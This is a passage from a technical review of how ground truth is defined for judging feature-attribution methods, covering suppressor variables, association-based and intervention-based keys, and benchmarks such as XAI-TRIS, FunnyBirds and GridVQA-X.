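Let X_j be a feature and Y the label. They are independent if p(x_j, y) = p(x_j) × p(y) for all values, and dependent otherwise. Wilming and colleagues define the set of features that an explanation may call important as

F = {j : X_j and Y are dependent}

They offer this as a necessary condition, so an explanation is wrong if it highlights a feature outside F, but it need not highlight every feature in F. Haufe and colleagues say that a method that follows this rule has the statistical association property, which they describe as "necessary, though not sufficient".

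Statistical association with the label can't be sufficient for a feature to be important to a model, because the association depends only on the data and the model may ignore the feature. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model ignored body mass index even though it was associated with the label. In a simulation in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), another such feature had an importance of 1.28 according to observational Shapley values and zero according to interventional ones.

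Because F depends only on the data, researchers can also estimate it for real datasets with standard statistical tests for dependence. The other definitions based on a task's design need an artificial task or a hand-drawn mask.

However, a tiny change in the data can change what the condition requires. Suppose x_2 = d + 0.001z instead of d. The second feature is now very slightly associated with the label, so an explanation may give it any score, although its role in the model has hardly changed. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, acknowledge that real suppressors will rarely be perfectly independent of the label and that the correct importance is then unclear.

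### The case for requiring association

The strongest case for this test comes from scientific discovery. If an explanation highlights a brain region as important for predicting a disease, researchers will usually assume the region is related to the disease and may spend years studying it. If the region is a suppressor, they could be studying something that only helped the model subtract noise.

Haufe and colleagues also discuss choosing what to change in order to get a better outcome. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would flip the model's decision. In the worked example, if the decision depends on whether the output is positive, the nearest point on the boundary to (4, 3) is (3.5, 3.5), so the explanation recommends lowering x_1 and raising x_2. This would change the output, but raising x_2 can't affect the label in the real world. (Lowering x_1 can't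 either, because the label influences x_1 and not the other way round, so association alone doesn't identify good targets for treatment.)

Suppressors also complicate checks on models and data. A doctor who sees a high score for sex in the blood marker example might conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. Another doctor, who knows it doesn't, might reject an accurate model. A high score for sex in a hiring model could mean that the model discriminates, or that it removes the effect of sex from some other feature.

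### The linear benchmark

To measure how often explanation methods credit suppressors, Wilming and colleagues created pictures of 8 × 8 pixels with two classes. Each picture is a weighted sum of three components:

x = λ_1 a y + λ_2 d ρ + λ_3 η

The label y is +1 or −1, and the signal pattern a has blobs in the upper left and lower left corners. The distractor pattern d, whose strength ρ is random and unrelated to the label, has blobs in the upper left and upper right corners. The last term, η, is noise correlated across pixels.

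The two patterns overlap in the upper left corner. A model can use the upper right corner to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the overlap, as the earlier model subtracted x_2 from x_1. The ground truth contains only the pixels of the signal pattern, so any importance assigned to the right half of the picture counts as a false positive.

The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 pictures at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. These classifiers reached nearly perfect accuracy at the highest strength. The main score was how often a pixel in the key outranked one outside it (0.5 is chance). The 2021 results at the highest signal strength fell into three groups:

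| Methods | Score |
|---|---|
| Activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Nearly 1 |
| SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation, Deep Taylor Decomposition | Moderate |
| LIME, permutation feature importance | About 0.6 |

Deep Taylor Decomposition is related to layer-wise relevance propagation. Permutation feature importance shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the error grows. Both permutation feature importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which contains only the signal.

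The methods in the top group all relate the model's output to the features in the training data. The simplest, the activation pattern, gives each feature its covariance with the output:

a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x))

In the worked example, f(x) = z, so x_1 gets Cov(z + d, z) = Var(z) and x_2 gets Cov(d, z) = 0. FIRM measures how much the average output varies with the value of one feature. PatternNet and PatternAttribution apply the idea of activation patterns to each neuron of a network.

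These good scores don't show that the methods explain individual decisions well. Wilming and colleagues noticed that the maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution for single pictures closely matched each method's average map and barely resembled the pictures. In this benchmark the ground truth is the same for every picture, so a method could score perfectly by always returning the same map.

The second score, precision at a high threshold, largely ignores pixels that a method leaves out. It is better suited to a test that gives only a necessary condition for importance, because a model may use only some of the pixels in F. The methods ranked similarly on both scores.

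### Two features are enough

The 2023 analysis by Wilming and colleagues showed that these false positives don't require images or a deep network. They used two features with correlated noise and derived formulas for each method's scores. Only the first feature contains the label, which is +1 or −1. The noise in the two features has standard deviations s_1 and s_2 and correlation c. The best linear model then has weights in the ratio

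w_2 / w_1 = −c × s_1 / s_2

If the noise is uncorrelated, the second feature, the suppressor, gets no weight. With c = 0.8, s_1² = 0.8 and s_2² = 0.5, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to that of the only informative feature is about −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. The ratio can exceed 2 in magnitude, so ignoring all but the highest scores doesn't solve the problem.

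For the simpler worked example, the scores at the input (4, 3) are as follows, again with normally distributed z and d of variance 1:

| Method | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley values, interventional | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley values, observational | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

LIME's weights are approximately proportional to the gradient here, so it credits x_2 too. Observational Shapley values take correlations into account but still have this problem. They average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. When x_2 comes first, it doesn't change the best guess. When x_1 comes first, the best guess is 2, and adding x_2 corrects it to 1, a change of −1, so the average for x_2 is −0.5. The version that Chen and colleagues recommended for studying data can therefore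 also credit a feature unrelated to the label.

Tests that delete features have the same property. In the 2023 analysis, removing the suppressor increases the model's error, so a deletion test gives higher scores to methods that highlight it. A method can't fully satisfy both that test and the association condition on this task.

### XAI-TRIS: the image version

Linear models rarely need attribution methods, so Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the benchmark to tasks that require nonlinear networks. Each picture has 64 × 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, in the form of a T or an L. There are four tasks, with 40,000 pictures for each combination of task and background:

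| Task | What determines the class |
|---|---|
| LIN | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| MULT | The same shapes in the same places, multiplied with the background |
| RIGID | A T or an L at a random position and rotation |
| XOR | Both shapes appear in every picture; the class depends on whether they have the same sign (both added or both subtracted) or opposite signs |

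The backgrounds are white noise (every pixel varies independently), smoothed noise, or ImageNet photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the pixels around a shape can be used to estimate the noise underneath it and can act as suppressors.

In LIN and MULT, the ground-truth mask covers the places of both shapes, even though each picture contains only one, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. An identity mask would be empty for the absent shape. This mask can mark where that shape would have been, but only because each shape has a fixed place.

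Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods on up to three kinds of model, keeping only tasks on which the models reached at least 80% accuracy. In the 2023 results, most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, and the share of importance inside the key dropped most clearly for RIGID. No method was best in every case, and networks with similar accuracy often received very different explanations.

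A Laplace filter, which finds edges in a picture without using the network, beat nearly every method on RIGID and XOR with smoothed noise. Clark and colleagues warn that the shapes in RIGID stand out unusually clearly, which helps an edge filter. Smoothing the background should help too, since it leaves the shapes as the main source of sharp edges.

The paper attributes the drop on smoothed noise to suppressors, and some of its data supports this. On LIN, the linear model reached 100% accuracy with smoothed noise but 89.7% with white noise, although the signal was weaker with smoothed noise (a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.03). This is probably because the model could use surrounding pixels to cancel the noise. But the different signal strengths also make the comparison harder to interpret. For MULT, the weight was 0.64 with white noise and only 0.04 with smoothed noise, so the weaker signal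 may explain some of the drop.

### Features that matter only in combination

The association condition fails on a simple task. Let x_1 and x_2 be independent coin tosses with values +1 and −1, and let the label be

y = x_1 × x_2

If x_1 = 1, then y = x_2, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If x_1 = −1, then y = −x_2, which is also equally likely to be +1 or −1. So x_1 is independent of the label, and by symmetry x_2 is too. The set F is therefore empty, and no feature is important according to the condition, even though a model that multiplies the two features is always right.

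*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) uses a product of this kind to argue that looking at one feature at a time is insufficient. The paper prints the example with the values 0 and 1, but it doesn't work with those values because x_1 = 1 raises the probability that y = 1 from 1/4 to 1/2. Wilming and colleagues had acknowledged in 2021 that in some image tasks the information may lie only in the dependencies between features.

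XOR in XAI-TRIS has the same structure. The T and the L are each positive in half the pictures of each class, so no single pixel of either shape is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues nevertheless include both shapes in the key and state that it agrees with the association definition, which is not strictly true. The key fits only their looser rule, under which a feature may be important if it is associated with the label "by construction". The RIGID key is likewise closer to an identity mask than to F, because it follows the shape from picture to picture, while F is one fixed set for the whole dataset.

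One fix is to call a feature important if it is associated with the label given the other features. This includes both factors of the product, but it also lets suppressors back in, because x_2 in the worked example determines the label once x_1 is known.

No rule based on the data alone can separate the two cases, because they differ only in what causes what. Suppose that y and x_2 are the independent coin tosses and that x_1 = y × x_2, so x_2 scrambles the label. Since x_2 × x_2 = 1, y still equals x_1 × x_2. The distribution of the data and the best model are the same as before. But in the first case both features produce the label, while in the second x_2 is only a disturbance.

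### Methods designed to avoid false positives

Martin and Haufe use causal knowledge in a modified Shapley value called cc-Shapley. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate eaten in grams and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. A reading of 125 is exactly what the formula predicts for a diabetic who ate nothing, and also for a healthy person who ate 100 grams. Given the reading, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, so observational Shapley values count carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes. Someone could misread this as a sign that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

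Ordinary Shapley values measure what a feature adds when the others are observed. cc-Shapley instead sets the others by intervention, which cuts them off from their usual causes. If someone sets the glucose value by hand, it no longer contains information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. cc-Shapley still counts the correction for breakfast but attributes it to glucose. In the two coin-toss tasks, it credits both features when they produce the label, and only x_1 when x_2 is a disturbance.

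The method requires a causal graph, which researchers rarely have. It also fits new models to the data for every combination of features, so it explains the relationship between the features and the label instead of one trained network. Martin and Haufe did not apply it to images, where a pixel has no fixed meaning.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, by Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), stays closer to the network. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around one input, for example with LIME, which gives weights w. It then takes real training examples near that input and computes, in the simplest case,

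a_j = Cov(x_j, w·x) / Var(w·x)

In the worked example, LIME's weights are proportional to (1, −1), and PatternLocal turns them into scores proportional to (1, 0). Gjølbye and colleagues use the linear model's output in this step rather than the true label, because using the label would explain the task instead of the network.

In their 2025 tests on XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on XOR and RIGID, although edge filters matched or beat it on RIGID with smoothed noise. The researchers tuned every method's settings against the ground truth, so the results show each method at its best. PatternLocal also needs each feature to have roughly the same meaning across training examples, which is more likely with standardised brain scans than with ordinary photographs.

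PatternLocal's results also depend on the width of the neighbourhood. In a very narrow one, the nearby examples are spread about equally in every direction, so the correlations between features disappear and PatternLocal returns roughly the weights it started with, including the weight on the suppressor. In a wide one, the linear model may no longer describe the network. Gjølbye and colleagues demonstrate the method on a three-feature version of XOR, where it gives the suppressor almost no credit. It does credit the other two features, although each is independent of the label on its own. The method therefore doesn't strictly satisfy the association condition either, which is an advantage in this case.

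*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines a simpler remedy, transforming the inputs to remove the correlation between them. In the worked example, the second weight is as large as the first before the most symmetric version of this transformation and half as large after it. The second weight doesn't fall to zero because the new second feature is a mixture of x_1 and x_2 and is now associated with the label.

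### The objection that the model uses the suppressor

The model x_1 − x_2 depends on x_2 as strongly as on x_1. If the sensor for x_2 breaks and reports zero, the output for the input (4, 3) rises from 1 to 4. An explanation that gives x_2 a score of zero therefore describes the model incorrectly, and an engineer who relied on it might think the sensor was unnecessary.

Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which features influence the output can be useful, for instance in finding faults. Haufe and colleagues go further and question what it means for such a model to "use" a feature. Suppose the disturbance itself changes from 3 to 5. Both features change with it, to 6 and 5, and the output is still 1. Across the data, the output is independent of x_2 because the model removes the disturbance completely.

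The two sides change different things. Overwriting x_2 at the model's input breaks its link with x_1 and changes the output, whereas changing the disturbance in the world preserves the link and does not change the output. The first kind of change matters to someone maintaining the system, and the second to someone asking whether the model's decisions vary with age or sex among real patients.

The distinction also matters when a model is applied to new data. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a model trained to remove a disturbance doesn't necessarily get worse when the disturbance is absent. In the worked example, x_1 then equals z, x_2 equals 0, and the output is still correct. A model that relies on a shortcut, however, may fail when the shortcut disappears. An attribution method can give a high score to a feature that an expert considers irrelevant in either case, so the attribution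 alone doesn't show which kind of model it is.

Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that both influence the model and are associated with the label. In the worked example, this leaves x_1. But the discarded features deserve attention too. A feature that influences an accurate model without being associated with the label may be a suppressor, part of a combination like the product of two coin tosses, or something the model picked up by chance from its training data.

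## Importance as the change when a part is removed

An engineer who wants to know how much a model depends on the sensor for x_2 can disconnect the sensor and watch how the output changes. The intervention definition treats the result of this experiment as the ground truth for the importance of every part of the input, whether or not the part is related to the label.

### The definition

Divide an input x into K parts that don't overlap, such as the beak, wings and tail of a bird. Choose a rule for removing a part, and let f be the model's score for one class. As in the disc example, the importance of part j is

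g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

A positive g_j means the part raised the score, and a negative g_j means the part lowered it. The key therefore gives every part a rank, a sign and a size, but only for one network and one input. Computing it takes K + 1 runs of the network, one with every part present and one for each part removed.

The formula doesn't use the correct label, so the key describes the network even when the network is wrong. For example, someone could take the CLEVR-XAI network that labelled a yellow ball "brown", remove each object from the image in turn, and run the network again. If only removing the small brown cylinder changed the score for "brown", the key would mark the cylinder as important, even though it lies outside the mask of the ball.

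The output in the formula can be the logit, which is the raw score the network computes for a class, or the probability, which also depends on the logits of the other classes. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) divides the drop in probability by the original probability. If masking a yellow beak lowers the probability of a species from 0.8 to 0.2, the beak's importance is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75.

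*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies removal to text. It assumes that if a piece of text influenced a language model's response, removing it should make that response less probable. One of its tests adds up the attribution scores in each set of pieces and checks whether removing sets with higher totals causes larger drops in the response's probability.

*ConEx* uses the drop in its explanation method, to weight each concept in the heatmap. LIME, SHAP and RISE also compare outputs with and without parts of the input. A method that removed the same parts by the same rule as the benchmark would reproduce the benchmark's ground truth exactly, so a high score partly reflects how closely a method's procedure resembles the benchmark's.

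### Keeping the altered picture familiar

Painting a grey patch over part of a photograph creates an out-of-distribution input, so some of the drop in the score may come from the patch itself. In their review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust ordinary deletion tests on images.

The designer can reduce the problem by making the altered picture look natural, or by training the network on pictures with missing parts so that such pictures are no longer unusual to it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) did both in *FunnyBirds*.

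They modelled cartoon birds in three dimensions, with five removable parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. There are 4 beaks, 6 wings, 4 feet, 3 eyes and 9 tails, which gives

4 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 9 = 2,592

possible birds. The researchers picked 50 of these combinations at random as the classes, and rendered 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary from picture to picture. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test pictures correctly.

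Because the pictures are rendered, removing a beak means drawing the same scene again without it. The body always stays, so no part is left floating. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never produces a valid bird of another class.

The researchers also removed between zero and five randomly chosen parts from the birds in half of the training pictures. A bird with missing parts may fit several classes, so they treated every class that contains all the remaining parts as equally correct. If only a beak and feet remain and three classes have both, all three are correct.

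The researchers also removed background objects to test whether the networks ignored the background, which identity benchmarks usually have to assume. For six of the seven network designs, removing a background object lowered the logit by less than 5% in at least 99% of cases. For the B-cos network, a design meant to be easier to explain, the figure was 87%.

### The single-deletion score

To compare a heatmap with the key, Hesse and colleagues add up the relevance inside each part and rank the five parts by their totals. They rank the parts again by how much the logit of the correct class falls when each one is removed. The single-deletion score is

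SD = 1/2 + ρ/2, averaged over the test pictures

where ρ is the rank correlation between the two orders. A score of 1 means that the orders always agree, 0.5 means no correlation, and 0 means that they are always reversed.

Here is an invented example:

| | Beak | Tail | Wings | Feet | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit, g_j | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Relevance inside the part | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

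The heatmap swaps the beak with the tail and the feet with the eyes. The rank correlation is 0.8, so the score is 0.9.

The score uses only the order of the drops, although the key also contains their sizes. Suppose the drops are 5, 3, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. A heatmap that ranks the first two parts correctly but reverses the last three scores 0.8. Some of the lost points on this benchmark may therefore come from misordering parts that hardly affect the network.

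### Weak correctness in all 24 pairings

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table shows the 2023 single-deletion scores for two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Rollout and Chefer LRP were designed for transformers. Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across layers, and Chefer LRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

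| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Rollout | – | – | 0.76 |
| Chefer LRP | – | – | 0.74 |

Four more pairings use specially designed networks. BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the picture, scored 0.76. The B-cos network scored 0.69, and X-DNN, a ResNet-50 without constant bias terms, scored 0.60. ProtoPNet, which explains a decision by pointing to similar patches in training pictures, scored only 0.24. The remaining three pairings use LIME and have no score because the researchers treated its output as a yes-or-no map, which can't rank the parts.

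The best of the 21 scores is 0.79, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58. The median is 0.65, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.30. The results also depend heavily on the network. RISE had the highest score in the table on the transformer but was close to chance on ResNet-50. Small differences in score mean little, since training a network a second time changed the score by up to 0.03 in the six pairings the researchers checked.

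The methods were much better at finding a set of important parts than at ranking them. Keeping only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important left VGG16's predicted class unchanged in 92% of the pictures, and removing those parts instead changed the class in 92%. Yet the single-deletion score for the same model and method was 0.67.

Hesse and colleagues suggest that correctness may be weak because the methods report relative importance poorly, or because a single number per part is too simple a description of the network. For ProtoPNet, poor localisation probably contributed too, since 26.3% of the patches it highlighted in test pictures did not touch any of the five parts. The researchers also warn against comparing different types of explanation directly, because there may be no single correct way to convert each type into part scores.

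FunnyBirds is still in use. Elisha and colleagues included it among their 2026 tests of faithfulness, alongside tests that alter ordinary photographs.

### What "ground truth" means here

Hesse and colleagues put "ground-truth" in quotation marks and call their importance scores estimates. They reason that the only complete account of how a network reaches its output is the network itself, which is too complicated to understand. An explanation therefore has to simplify the network, and so does a ground truth made of five numbers.

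The single-deletion key simplifies by treating the network as if it processed each part separately. Under this assumption the score would be a sum,

f(x) = c + h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4 + h_5

where each h_j depends only on part j and is zero when the part is absent. Removing part j would then lower the score by exactly h_j, whichever other parts were present. Real networks need not work this way, since two parts may be redundant or may matter only together. The researchers acknowledge this and defend the simplification on the grounds that most explanation methods also give each feature its own separate score.

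The key therefore contains both measurements and interpretations. The logit fell by 4.0 when the beak was removed, and this measurement is exact for that network and that picture. Concluding that the beak contributed 4.0 is an interpretation that assumes the parts are separate.

### Photographs: removing one patch in sixteen

An ordinary photograph cannot be rendered again without one of its parts, so Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) used only the second remedy, training on altered pictures, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 square patches, set one patch at a time to zero, and recorded the drop in the logit of the correct class. The in-domain single-deletion score is the average rank correlation between these drops and the relevance inside each patch. It runs from −1 to 1, so a score of 0, rather than 0.5, means no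 correlation.

Before the test, they trained each network further on photographs, half of which had one random patch missing. This exactly matches the mix of inputs in the test, where each of the 16 drops is measured by comparing an intact photograph with one missing a patch, so half of the inputs are intact and each patch is missing equally often.

An earlier protocol, ROAR, also retrains the network on altered pictures, but it deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest. Each attribution method is then evaluated on a different network, which makes comparisons unfair. The deleted area can also reveal the class. If ROAR deletes a fish that a method highlighted, the fish-shaped hole still shows that there was a fish. Random square patches avoid both problems, because their positions depend neither on the attribution method nor on the content of the picture.

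The table shows some of the 2024 results for ResNet-50. The first column is for the original network, which was not trained on images with missing patches, and the second is for the network with the extra training.

| Method | Original network | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
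| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Gradient | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on the original network but below one version of Integrated Gradients after the extra training. The ranking of all tested methods changed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two conditions. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on whether the network is familiar with the removals. That is plausible, but the comparison is between two different networks, so the scores could have changed partly because the extra training changed what the network uses.

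The best score for a standard ResNet-50 is only about 0.26, so the weak correctness on FunnyBirds was not just due to its cartoon birds. The scores also depend on the number of patches. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, although their order stayed similar.

BagNet scored 0.797, far above everything else. It computes its class score by adding up evidence from small regions, so it nearly satisfies the assumption of separate parts, and its heatmap shows the numbers it adds up. The gap between BagNet and the other networks may therefore come from both the attribution methods and the assumption behind the key, which fits ordinary networks less well.

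### Does the extra training change the model?

One possible objection is that this procedure explains a different network from the existing one, because training with parts missing can change which features a network uses and how it reacts when they are removed. Hesse and colleagues concede that the training could alter the model's behaviour, and they respond with measurements.

ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs was 76.1% before the extra training and 76.9% after it. The probability it gave to the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, while the original ResNet-50 and the original VGG-16 differed by 0.133. The Grad-CAM heatmaps of ResNet-50 before and after training differed by 0.047, compared with 0.193 between the two original networks. The photographs that most strongly activated randomly chosen channels in the last convolutional layer were also much the same before and after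 training.

This is good evidence that the network treats intact photographs similarly, but the comparison is lenient because two networks of different designs should differ more than two versions of one network. Comparing two ResNet-50s trained from different random starts would be a stricter test.

The reply is weaker for altered photographs, which supply the second term of g_j. For each photograph, the researchers also deleted the patch whose absence hurt accuracy most. The original ResNet-50 then classified 41.9% of the photographs correctly, and the retrained one 54.0%. The extra training is intended to produce this improvement, but as a result the two networks can have different keys even if they agree on every intact photograph. BagNet, which had the best score, also changed the most on intact photographs, where its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.4%.

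The objection takes a different form for FunnyBirds. Its networks exist only for the benchmark, so there is no earlier bird classifier that the key could misdescribe, but their training still affects the key. If four parts are enough to identify a bird's class, the training label stays the same when the fifth is missing, so training rewards the network for not depending on any one part. The measured importances are correct for these networks, but a bird classifier trained only on complete birds might have quite different ones.

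A user therefore has to choose between a ground truth that describes the original network but includes its reactions to strange inputs, and one that avoids most of those reactions but describes a modified network.

### Silhouettes and time series

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the intervention key to three other kinds of data. The first two come directly from FunnyBirds.

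To make silhouettes, the researchers coloured every part of the bird white and everything else black. Some classes had differed only in colour and now looked identical, so the researchers dropped three and kept 47. They removed a part by turning its pixels black. Where a wing lies in front of the body, this leaves a wing-shaped hole, whereas the original FunnyBirds would show the body behind it.

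For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance from a central point to each point on the outline, giving a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers. To remove a part, they deleted it from the picture and traced the outline again, using the same central point. An eye inside the outline does not affect the sequence, so its importance is always zero. Removing a wing can shorten the outline and move later points to earlier positions in the sequence, so a drop in the score may be partly due to this shift.

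The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89 for the silhouette classifier and 0.63 for the time-series classifier. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that these scores don't invalidate the keys, because an intervention measures a part's effect on the model however accurate the model is. That follows from the definition, but an identity key for the time-series classifier would be much harder to defend.

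The third kind of data is a table with three numerical features. The results below use SIM, the overlap between the explanation and the key, where 1 is a perfect match. T-SHAP computes Shapley values for stretches of a time series. LORE explains a decision with rules, which the researchers converted into feature scores.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
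| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

Silhouette scores vary widely around their averages. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation is 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.49 for scores between 0 and 1 with the same average. Most pictures must therefore have scores near 0 or 1, with few close to the average.

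Changing the metric also reverses the order of the methods. LIME has the lowest SIM on silhouettes but the highest score, 0.932, on a measure of how well relevant pixels outrank randomly drawn ones. The gradient method is near the top on SIM but scores 0.500 on the second measure, which is chance level. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME first divides the picture into segments, which separates the white bird from the black background. It can then do well on the second measure without identifying which part of the bird mattered.

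On time series, RISE performed best and KernelSHAP performed far worse than the other methods. The researchers suggest that KernelSHAP did poorly because it treated each of the many time steps as a separate feature, and perhaps also because they gave it only a small set of reference examples to save computation.

### When "removal" means one step in a hundred

The gradient method's high score of 0.980 on the table follows almost automatically from how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define removal. Their features take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and they "remove" a feature by lowering it one step, for example from 0.80 to 0.79.

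They chose this rule for good reasons. It needs no baseline value, and the altered input is always another point on the same grid, so it isn't out of distribution. But for such a small step,

g_j = f(x) − f(x with x_j lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × ∂f/∂x_j

The right-hand side is the gradient times a constant. SIM first scales each set of scores to add up to 1, so the constant cancels. The gradient method's scores are therefore nearly the same as the answer key's.

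The weighted sum of sines that determines the labels shows how close they are. Before the threshold that turns it into two classes, it is

f(x) = 0.5 sin(πx_1/2) + 0.25 sin(πx_2/2) + 0.125 sin(πx_3/2)

At x = (0.80, 0.20, 0.50), three ways of measuring importance give these shares:

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the feature by one step (the key) | 33% | 49% | 18% |
| Gradient | 32% | 49% | 18% |
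| Lower the feature to zero | 74% | 12% | 14% |

The gradient has a SIM of 0.996 with the key. For a sum like this, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero returns exactly the last row, which has a SIM of 0.58 with the key. Its score is lower because it measures a larger change than the one used for the key, although it measures that change correctly. If the researchers had defined removal as lowering a feature to zero, Integrated Gradients would score 1 on this function and the gradient would score 0.58.

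The trained network finally converts its output into a probability. This multiplies all three derivatives by the same factor, so it doesn't separate the gradient from the key. The published scores fit this account, with the gradient at 0.980 and Integrated Gradients at 0.642. These scores are poor evidence that the gradient would find the features whose complete removal matters most.

### Intervening on the model or on the labelling rule

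An intervention can also test the rule that assigns the labels, without involving a trained network. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark that does this. Each picture is a grid of coloured shapes, paired with a question such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The red squares to the left are the targets, the blue circle is the anchor, and all other objects are distractors.

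They argue that changing a distractor can't change the correct answer y:

P(y | do(change a distractor)) = P(y)

The "do" marks an intervention, which is a direct change to the object. They conclude that the targets and the anchor are the only correct explanation, and that any relevance assigned to a distractor is an error. The equation holds for removing a distractor, but it needs a restriction because turning a yellow triangle on the left into a red square would add a target and change the count.

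But y is the correct answer to the question rather than the network's answer. The resulting key is a mask of the targets and the anchor, so it belongs with the identity definition even though it is justified in terms of interventions. The key describes a network only if the network follows the rule.

Belsare and colleagues address this by training two networks of the same design. The first learned from pictures with extra red squares in the wrong places, so it had to use the spatial relation. The second learned from pictures in which every red square is a target, so it could answer correctly by counting all the red squares. The second network scored 100% on pictures like these but 49% on pictures with misplaced squares. It still scored 100% on questions without a spatial relation, which is strong evidence that it had learned to count all the red squares.

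Suppose that a picture has three red squares, two to the left of the blue circle and one to the right. The table compares the correct answer with the answer of a network that simply counts red squares:

| Picture | Correct answer | Network that counts red squares |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 |
| Right-hand square removed | 2 | 2 |
| Blue circle moved to the far left | 0 | 3 |

The right-hand square affects the network despite being irrelevant to the rule, and the position of the blue circle has no effect even though it determines the correct answer. A faithful heatmap would therefore highlight all three squares and not the circle, but it would lose points under the rule-based key for highlighting the right-hand square.

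In the published results, MultiSHAP, which applies Shapley values to combinations of image patches and words, placed 69% of its relevance inside the key for the shortcut network and 62% for the other. Belsare and colleagues count this as a failure because the network with the worse reasoning scored higher, but the higher score can be correct. Every red square in the shortcut network's training pictures is a target, so a perfectly faithful heatmap of the shortcut would lie entirely inside the key on those pictures and score 100%.

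The result for MultiViz, a gradient-based method, is harder to defend because it placed about 44% of its relevance inside the key for both networks, although they answer in different ways. However, two heatmaps can have the same share of relevance inside a mask and highlight different objects. Removing the objects one at a time and computing g_j for each network would give each network its own key, which the labelling rule can't do because it is the same for both.

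## What a removal measures: redundant parts, joint parts and replacement values

Removing objects one at a time works well for a network that counts red squares, because each square adds 1 to the output regardless of which others are present. If either of two squares is enough for the answer, or if the answer needs both, the drop from a single removal is harder to interpret.

### Two squares, three rules

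Suppose three handwritten networks, whose rules are known exactly, receive a picture with two red squares, A and B. "A or B" outputs 1 if at least one square is present, "A and B" outputs 1 only if both are, and "A + B" outputs the number of squares.

| Squares present | A or B | A and B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "A or B", removing either square alone changes nothing, so each has an importance of 0, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. A key built from single removals would mark nothing in the picture as important, even though the network responds only to the squares. The flower with five identical petals is a more extreme case, since removing any four of them changes nothing.

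Under either rule, "A and B" or "A + B", removing one square lowers the output by 1, so each square has an importance of 1. Single removals therefore don't distinguish the rules, even though removing both squares lowers the output by 1 for "A and B" and by 2 for "A + B".

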